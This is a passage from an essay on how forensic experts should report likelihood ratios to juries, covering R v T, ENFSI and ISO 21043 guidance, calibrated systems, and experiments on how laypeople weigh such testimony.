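Jurors may also set different thresholds, since few courts say what probability "beyond a reasonable doubt" requires. Hedden cites an experiment by Kagehiro and Stanton that defined three legal standards as probabilities of 0.51, 0.71 and 0.91. Higher standards led to fewer findings of guilt or liability, as they should. The effect was much weaker when people got the usual verbal definitions.

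Even a juror who cares only about accuracy may have a reason not to vote sincerely. Suppose conviction must be unanimous, the threshold for conviction is 0.9, and a juror gives guilt a probability of 0.6. This juror's vote matters only if the other eleven vote guilty. If the juror thinks eleven guilty votes have a likelihood ratio of 10, those votes would raise the odds of guilt to 15 to 1, a probability of 0.94, so the juror should vote guilty. But as Hedden notes, if the others reason in the same way, their votes may no longer show what they believe.

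In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that majority voting can make a jury more accurate than its individual members. If each juror is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others, the majority on a jury of eleven is right about 75% of the time, and larger juries do better still. But jurors who hear the same misleading evidence will tend to make the same mistake. Dietrich and List showed that when jurors share the same evidence, even an enormous jury is right only as often as the evidence supports the correct verdict.

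Majority voting can also produce a set of findings that no single juror holds. Suppose a civil claim has four elements and nine of twelve jurors must agree. Three jurors doubt the first element, another three doubt the second, and so on. If the court asks about each element separately, each passes by nine votes to three and the claim succeeds, but if it asks about the whole claim, all twelve jurors say no because each doubts one element.

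## What an expert should tell the court

Forensic writers have made three main proposals about what experts should tell the court. An expert could state a likelihood ratio and defend it under questioning, describe how well the method has performed in tests and leave the jurors to weigh the evidence, or report the output of a statistical system that researchers have calibrated and tested. The proposals differ over whose likelihood ratio the jury should use.

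### The calculation in *R v T*

In *R v T*, the footwear examiner multiplied four factors: 5 for the sole pattern, 10 for the size, 2 for the wear and 1 for the damage. The product was 100, which corresponded to "moderate" support on the verbal scale the examiner used. The examiner kept the calculation in notes and left it out of the report to the court.

The national sales figures give a factor of about 300 instead of 5, which would have raised the product to about 6,000. *Lay Understanding of Forensic Statistics* (Thompson and Newman, 2015) lists the phrases that a British association of forensic science providers recommended in 2009, and 6,000 falls under "strong support". The choice of comparison shoes therefore determined which phrase the jury heard, and nobody could question that choice because they did not know about it.

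The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2010. It criticised the examiner for not disclosing the calculation, and it thought the footwear data were too uncertain to support one anyway. It wanted experts to use likelihood ratios only for DNA and perhaps for other fields with a firm statistical base. A footwear examiner could still say that a shoe might have made a mark, and could give a more definite opinion based on experience, but should not call that opinion "scientific".

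Forensic statisticians objected strongly to the ruling. In a 2011 position statement with 31 authors and supporters, Aitken, Evett and others argued that a likelihood ratio is a way of reasoning about evidence, which an expert can use with or without a database. Morrison agreed in a separate reply, though he strongly preferred measurements, relevant data and tests. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) still calls the ruling an infamous example of judges misunderstanding the ratio.

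The statisticians were right about the logic. An opinion from experience is no less personal than a calculation, and it is harder to examine. But the judges had reason to worry about ratios that weren't based on good data. Morrison and colleagues cite a study in which handwriting experts estimated how common various features were and were off by 20 percentage points on average. An expert who estimates that 25% of writers have a feature, when only 5% do, will give it a factor of 4 instead of 20.

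### A ratio that the expert defends

In 2015 the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) published a guideline for experts who evaluate evidence. As Morrison and colleagues describe it, an expert who has no statistical model should assign a number to the probability of the findings under H1 and another under H2, divide the first by the second, and only then choose a phrase. In the burglary case, the expert's probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001 give a ratio of 500, which becomes "moderately strong support". That phrase covers ratios from 100 to 1,000, so a juror who hears only the words cannot recover the number. Risinger thinks the levels on such scales are too broad.

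Gittelson and colleagues leave jurors free to accept, reject or modify the expert's ratio after cross-examination. Lund and Iyer report that Evett, who signed the Gittelson response, had already accepted in 2015 that people who hear an opinion must decide for themselves how much weight to give it. The ratio is therefore the expert's own, and jurors choose whether to adopt it.

Biedermann and colleagues add that stating a probability is a personal decision. The expert could have given another number or declined to give one, and is accountable for the choice. This suggests that it is better to ask the expert "Why did you say 0.001 and not 0.01?" than "Is 500 correct?", which has no answer if there is no true ratio. Using 0.01 would have reduced the ratio from 500 to 50.

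An expert can answer such a question only by giving reasons. According to *Personal probabilities*, part of a University of Dundee guide, experts should disclose the knowledge behind their probabilities so that the court can audit it. The forensic scientist Christophe Champod told NIST that transparency about data and reasoning matters more to a jury than the statistical purity of the ratio.

A case from Los Angeles shows the benefit of disclosing figures to the court. After a robbery in 1964, a witness reported seeing a blonde woman with a ponytail run to a yellow car, where a bearded Black man was at the wheel. At the trial of a couple matching the description, a mathematician multiplied figures such as 1 in 10 for the car and 1 in 1,000 for an interracial couple, and arrived at 1 in 12 million. An appeal court rejected this calculation, partly because the figures were subjective estimates.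 The court could criticise the figures because they had been disclosed, unlike the factors in *R v T*.

This argument comes from the Royal Statistical Society and the Inns of Court College of Advocacy's *Statistics and probability for advocates* (2017), which also gives a reason to doubt it. It quotes the Law Commission for England and Wales, which found that advocates tend to attack an expert's credibility instead of testing the basis of the opinion. Being able to question a ratio gives little protection if advocates don't do so.

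### A record for jurors to weigh

Lund and Iyer want the expert to give the court test results and, where the likelihood ratio depends on a model, to show how it changes across defensible models. Jurors would then use this information to form their own likelihood ratios.

Lund and Iyer (2024) ask that expert communication be accurate, understandable and useful. They call a message accurate if an authoritative source can verify it. Experts are the authoritative source on their own opinions, and test results are the authoritative source on how a method performs. An expert who says "my ratio is 500" can therefore be accurate, but nobody can verify "the ratio is 500".

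Lund and Iyer also see no logical requirement for experts to use likelihood ratios at all. Reformers object to conclusions such as "identified" because to reach one, an expert must assume some prior odds and judge how bad a mistake would be. Lund and Iyer reply that this matters most if jurors simply believe the conclusion. A juror who treats "identified" as evidence, and asks how often the examiner uses it wrongly, does not adopt the examiner's prior odds. The objection still has some force, because an examiner who has heard about a confession may say "identified" more readily than in tests.

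### A calibrated system

Morrison wants the ratio to come from measurements and a statistical model, and tests to show that it correctly states the strength of the evidence. Suppose a voice-comparison system has only two outputs, 1,000 and 1/1,000. In tests, it outputs 1,000 for 98% of pairs of recordings from the same speaker and for 2% of pairs from different speakers, and 1/1,000 for the rest. An output of 1,000 is only 49 times as common for same-speaker pairs as for different-speaker pairs, so the system overstates the evidence. To calibrate it, an analyst relabels 1,000 as 49 and 1/1,000 as 1/49. Real systems can output any positive number, so analysts calibrate them by fitting a curve to the test results.

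One measure of how well such a system performs is the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

$$C_{\text{llr}} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_1}\sum_{H_1\text{ true}} \log_2\left(1 + \frac{1}{\text{LR}_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_2}\sum_{H_2\text{ true}} \log_2\left(1 + \text{LR}_j\right)\right]$$

Here N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of tests of each kind. The cost is related to de Finetti's squared penalty. It penalises the probability that a person would reach by starting from even odds and using the system's output. A useless system that always outputs 1 has a cost of 1, and lower is better. The system in the example has a cost of about 0.20 before calibration and 0.14 afterwards. Calibration makes misleading outputs less extreme but no rarer.

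Calibration gives jurors a reason to take an output of 49 at face value. That reason is only as strong as the resemblance between the tests and the case, which the expert and then each juror must judge.

### What ISO 21043 requires

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a voluntary standard on forensic interpretation in June 2025. It applies to opinions based directly on human judgement as well as those based on statistical models. *Forensic sciences* (2025) requires laboratories to have documented methods of interpretation that suit their intended use, and to justify and record any departure from them. An interpretation must address the customer's question and use relevant data and information within the examiner's expertise.

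The standard recommends validation but does not require it. Methods "should be supported by relevant validation studies", and ISO uses "should" for recommendations and "shall" for requirements. The standard covers categorical opinions as well as likelihood ratios, and probabilities that people assign as well as those from models. All three proposals therefore seem compatible with it.

*A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* takes a stricter approach, close to Morrison's. It favours transparent, reproducible methods that resist bias and have been calibrated and validated under casework conditions. A laboratory that relied on an examiner's well-documented judgement could apparently satisfy ISO's requirements and still fall short of what the guide favours.

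### Whose belief the words express

Experts can report the same ratio in ways that ask very different things of a juror:

| What the expert says | Whose belief it expresses | What it asks of the juror |
|---|---|---|
| "The evidence is 1,000 times more probable if H1 is true" | The expert's, though it sounds like a fact | To accept the ratio |
| "My probability of this evidence is 1,000 times higher if H1 is true" | The expert's | To decide whether to share it |
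| "Whatever your odds, multiply them by 1,000" | The expert's, presented as the juror's | To use the hybrid equation |
| "The evidence strongly supports H1" | The expert's, on a scale the juror may not know | To work out what "strongly" means |
| "In tests, this result was 1,000 times as common when H1 was true" | Nobody's, because it is a count | To decide whether the tests resemble the case |

An objectivist could defend wording that doesn't say whose probability it is, since everyone with the same information should arrive at the same ratio. A subjectivist should prefer "my probability", because a statement in those words is true whenever the expert is honest and calculates correctly.

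The instruction to multiply is the hardest to defend. The expert means to respect the jurors' prior odds, but is also telling them what their own likelihood ratio is. That would be wrong for the glazier on the burglary jury, whose ratio was 20 when the expert's was 500. The expert could fix the instruction by adding "if you agree with my assessment", so that jurors would at least know that the ratio is also theirs to assess.

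If the expert says "my", some jurors might dismiss the ratio as mere opinion, while others might defer even more to a confident witness. Morrison and colleagues' review of 17 papers on how laypeople understand likelihood ratios compares numbers, phrases and a mark on a line, but not wordings that differ in whose probability they express.

### How far people move

In many of the experiments in the review, participants give their odds before and after reading an expert's testimony. Dividing the later odds by the earlier ones gives the participant's own likelihood ratio for the testimony, which Morrison and colleagues call the effective likelihood ratio. It is usually far closer to 1 than the expert's ratio. When the expert gave a ratio of one million, the median effective ratio was often below 10. Testimony that used match probabilities or verbal phrases had much the same effect.

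Thompson, Grady and Morrison (2025), in *Does explaining the meaning of likelihood ratios improve lay understanding?*, used videos to make the task more like a trial. An expert compared a suspect's voice with a recording and reported a likelihood ratio of 30 or 3,000. Some participants also heard the expert explain what a likelihood ratio means. A person who starts at even odds and ends at odds of 30 may have applied Bayes' rule or transposed the conditional, so the researchers set such cases aside. Among the remaining participants, 7 of the 232 who heard the explanation (3%) multiplied their odds by the stated ratio, compared with 2 of the 272 who did not hear it (under 1%).

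More people gave the expert's ratio as their final odds, as someone who transposes the conditional would: 31 of 232 (13%) with the explanation and 47 of 272 (17%) without it. The explanation may have contributed to the mistake, because its first example started from even odds, where the ratio and the final odds are equal.

These results show that very few people use the hybrid equation, even when an expert teaches it to them. Morrison and colleagues call a response "orthodox" only if the participant's ratio is close to the expert's. But a juror may coherently give the expert's ratio much less weight, and the reviewers accept that discounting it can be reasonable. In the video experiment, participants who had a higher opinion of the testimony gave it more weight.

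### Distrust or misunderstanding

In a 2013 experiment by Kristy Martire and colleagues, participants read that shoeprint evidence had a ratio of 4.5, 450 or 495,000. They gave more weight to 450 than to 4.5, but no more to 495,000 than to 450, which looks like clear evidence that they misunderstood the ratios.

Distrust of examiners could produce the same pattern. Suppose a juror thinks that when a different shoe made the mark, examiners wrongly report a match in one comparison in ten. If a match is certain when H1 is true, the juror should treat a reported ratio of R as about 1/(1/R + 0.1). The three reported ratios become 3.1, 9.8 and 10, so this juror should respond to the difference between the first two and almost ignore the difference between the last two.

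In some experiments, researchers measured people's doubts about the evidence or told them how often mistakes occur. *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?* (Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson, 2013) reports two jury simulations, one with undergraduates and one with members of a county jury pool. Participants evaluated a DNA match in a hypothetical criminal case, and the researchers varied the probability that the laboratory would falsely report a match. On average, participants' judgements agreed with Bayes' rule, but they gave the DNA too much weight when false reports were much more likely than coincidental matches. In that situation, the rate of false reports limits the strength of a match as evidence, however rare the DNA profile.

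The response scale may explain part of the difference from other studies. Someone who starts at 20% and must answer in whole percentages can go no higher than 99%, and that change corresponds to an effective ratio of 396. Thompson and colleagues instead used a scale with steps such as "999,999 chances in 1 million". Morrison and colleagues suspect that people choose a position on such a scale without thinking much about the numbers, so any agreement with Bayes' rule may come from the scale rather than from people's reasoning.

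Thompson and Newman compared these explanations with 541 people recruited online. Participants read about a DNA comparison and a shoeprint comparison, with the strength of the evidence given as a match probability, a likelihood ratio or a phrase. They also estimated how likely a coincidence, a laboratory error and a frame-up were, and the researchers used the answers to calculate how much weight each person should give the evidence. The weight people gave DNA matched the calculation. They gave shoeprints less weight than their own answers justified, so the kinds of distrust the researchers measured do not explain everything.

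### Misread words and numbers

Describing the strength of evidence in words causes the most trouble when the evidence is weak. In Martire's 2013 experiment, a likelihood ratio of 4.5 made participants slightly more inclined to think the defendant guilty. The matching phrase, "weak or limited" support, made more than half of them *less* inclined to think so, according to NASW's *Helping jurors understand forensic reports*. The belief that a guilty man would have left better evidence would not explain this difference, because it would apply to the number too.

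In a 2014 follow-up, 64% of those who heard only the phrase moved in the wrong direction, compared with 13% of those who heard a number. Showing people the whole verbal scale reduced the 64% to 32%. These results support giving numbers, or at least showing the full scale beside the phrase.

A different problem with numbers is that people may transpose the conditional when interpreting them. Thompson and Newman asked participants whether statements that made this error were correct interpretations of the testimony. Of those who had heard a likelihood ratio, 86% accepted at least one such statement, compared with 78% for match probabilities and 26% for phrases. These results probably overstate the confusion, because the false statements were worded much like the numerical testimony and careless readers may have accepted them as familiar.

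Misreadings can also favour the defence. The defence attorney's fallacy is to treat a match as nearly worthless because other people would match too. Thompson reports in *Lay Reactions to Quantitative Statements about the Weight of Forensic Science Evidence* that, in the 2015 experiment, 32% of people who accepted only the transposed conditional would have convicted, compared with 3% of those who accepted only the defence attorney's fallacy and 15% of those who accepted neither. The fallacies may have influenced the verdicts, but people may also have agreed with whichever statement suited a verdict they already favoured.

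### Whether test results help

Experiments on performance data are most relevant to Lund and Iyer's proposal. In *Diagnostic information produces better calibrated judgments about forensic comparison evidence*, Ribeiro, McKimmie and Tangen (2022) gave 738 people a murder case in which a fingerprint was found on a windowsill. Half the conditions gave a likelihood ratio at one of five strengths, from 5 to several hundred thousand or more. The other half gave test results showing that examiners had judged 50%, 63%, 75%, 88% or 99% of pairs of prints correctly. People's ratings of how likely the print was to be the defendant's rose much more steeply with the examiners' accuracy than with the likelihood ratio.

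Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that people are more sensitive to performance data than to likelihood ratios. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the five strengths of evidence weren't equivalent in the two formats. Examiners who are right half the time provide no evidence. For someone who starts at even odds, the five accuracy levels should lead to probabilities from 50% to 99%, and the five ratios to probabilities from 83% to almost 100%. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would therefore also show a steeper rise for the performance data.

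A second experiment, with 499 people, combined the two kinds of information:

| What participants were told | Average rating that the print was the defendant's |
|---|---|
| Ratio of 5.5 million only | 84% |
| Ratio of 5.5 million, and examiners are 63% accurate | 66% |
| Examiners are 63% accurate | 63% |
| Ratio of 5.5 million, and examiners are 99% accurate | 90% |

The researchers had expected the huge ratio to influence people most, but people mostly followed the examiners' record, as Lund and Iyer would want. If examiners say "match" for 63 of 100 matching pairs and for 37 of 100 non-matching pairs, a juror who relies on that record should give a reported match a ratio of only 1.7, whatever number the examiner attaches to it.

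It is less clear that participants understood the record. A participant who started from even odds and applied a ratio of 1.7 would reach a probability of 63%, but so would one who just repeated the figure in the testimony. Researchers could tell the two apart with a case in which people start well away from even odds. Someone with prior odds of 1 to 100 should end at under 2%, and a person who still answered 63% would have transposed the conditional.

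Other studies of error rates disagree with one another. Thompson, Kaasa and Peterson found that verdicts responded sensibly to the probability of a false report. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a 1995 study in which a laboratory error rate of 0.1% or 2% made no difference to verdicts. In *Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence*, Nance and Morris report that comparatively large error rates, when they had any effect, made people *more* willing to convict. Perhaps some participants had feared even more errors. A lawyer who brings out an error rate to weaken the evidence therefore cannot count on it having that effect.

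### Choosing between the proposals

Jurors rarely use the ratio an expert states. That isn't a serious objection to ENFSI's approach if jurors are supposed to form their own, but the approach is much less successful at transferring the expert's assessment to them. Its main benefit may come through other people. In *R v T*, a defence expert who had seen the four factors could have told the jury why 5 was a debatable figure, without jurors needing to multiply anything.

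Lund and Iyer's proposal has the most encouraging experimental support, but only for its simplest part, which is telling jurors how often a method was right in tests. A statement like "right in 99 of 100 tests" is easy to grasp. No study in the review gave participants a range of ratios from different models, and a juror who learns that a ratio could be anywhere from 17 to 12,800 may not know what to do with that range. An expert could at least say which assumption matters most and what the ratio would be without it.

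Where suitable data exist, Morrison's proposal gives jurors the best reason to adopt a number. For many kinds of evidence there are no such data, and the expert can only give a judgement or say nothing. We also learn little from the experiments about how jurors would respond to the proposal, because the performance figures in them were error rates for yes-or-no decisions. Morrison and colleagues consider such rates unsuitable for a system that outputs ratios. Most jurors won't understand a cost of 0.14 unless the expert explains it.

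An expert could combine the proposals by giving a ratio, calling it "mine", explaining the reasons for it, and showing how often the method has produced such a ratio in relevant tests when H2 was true. If the tests support a ratio of only 400, the expert should not say "a million" without explaining what justifies the higher figure. Researchers have yet to test such a report on people who deliberate together, since every study in the review collected answers from individuals.

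Morrison and colleagues recommend that future experiments ask each participant for both their own odds after the testimony and the odds they would have if they applied the expert's ratio. The answers would help separate jurors who misunderstand an expert from those who understand but disagree.
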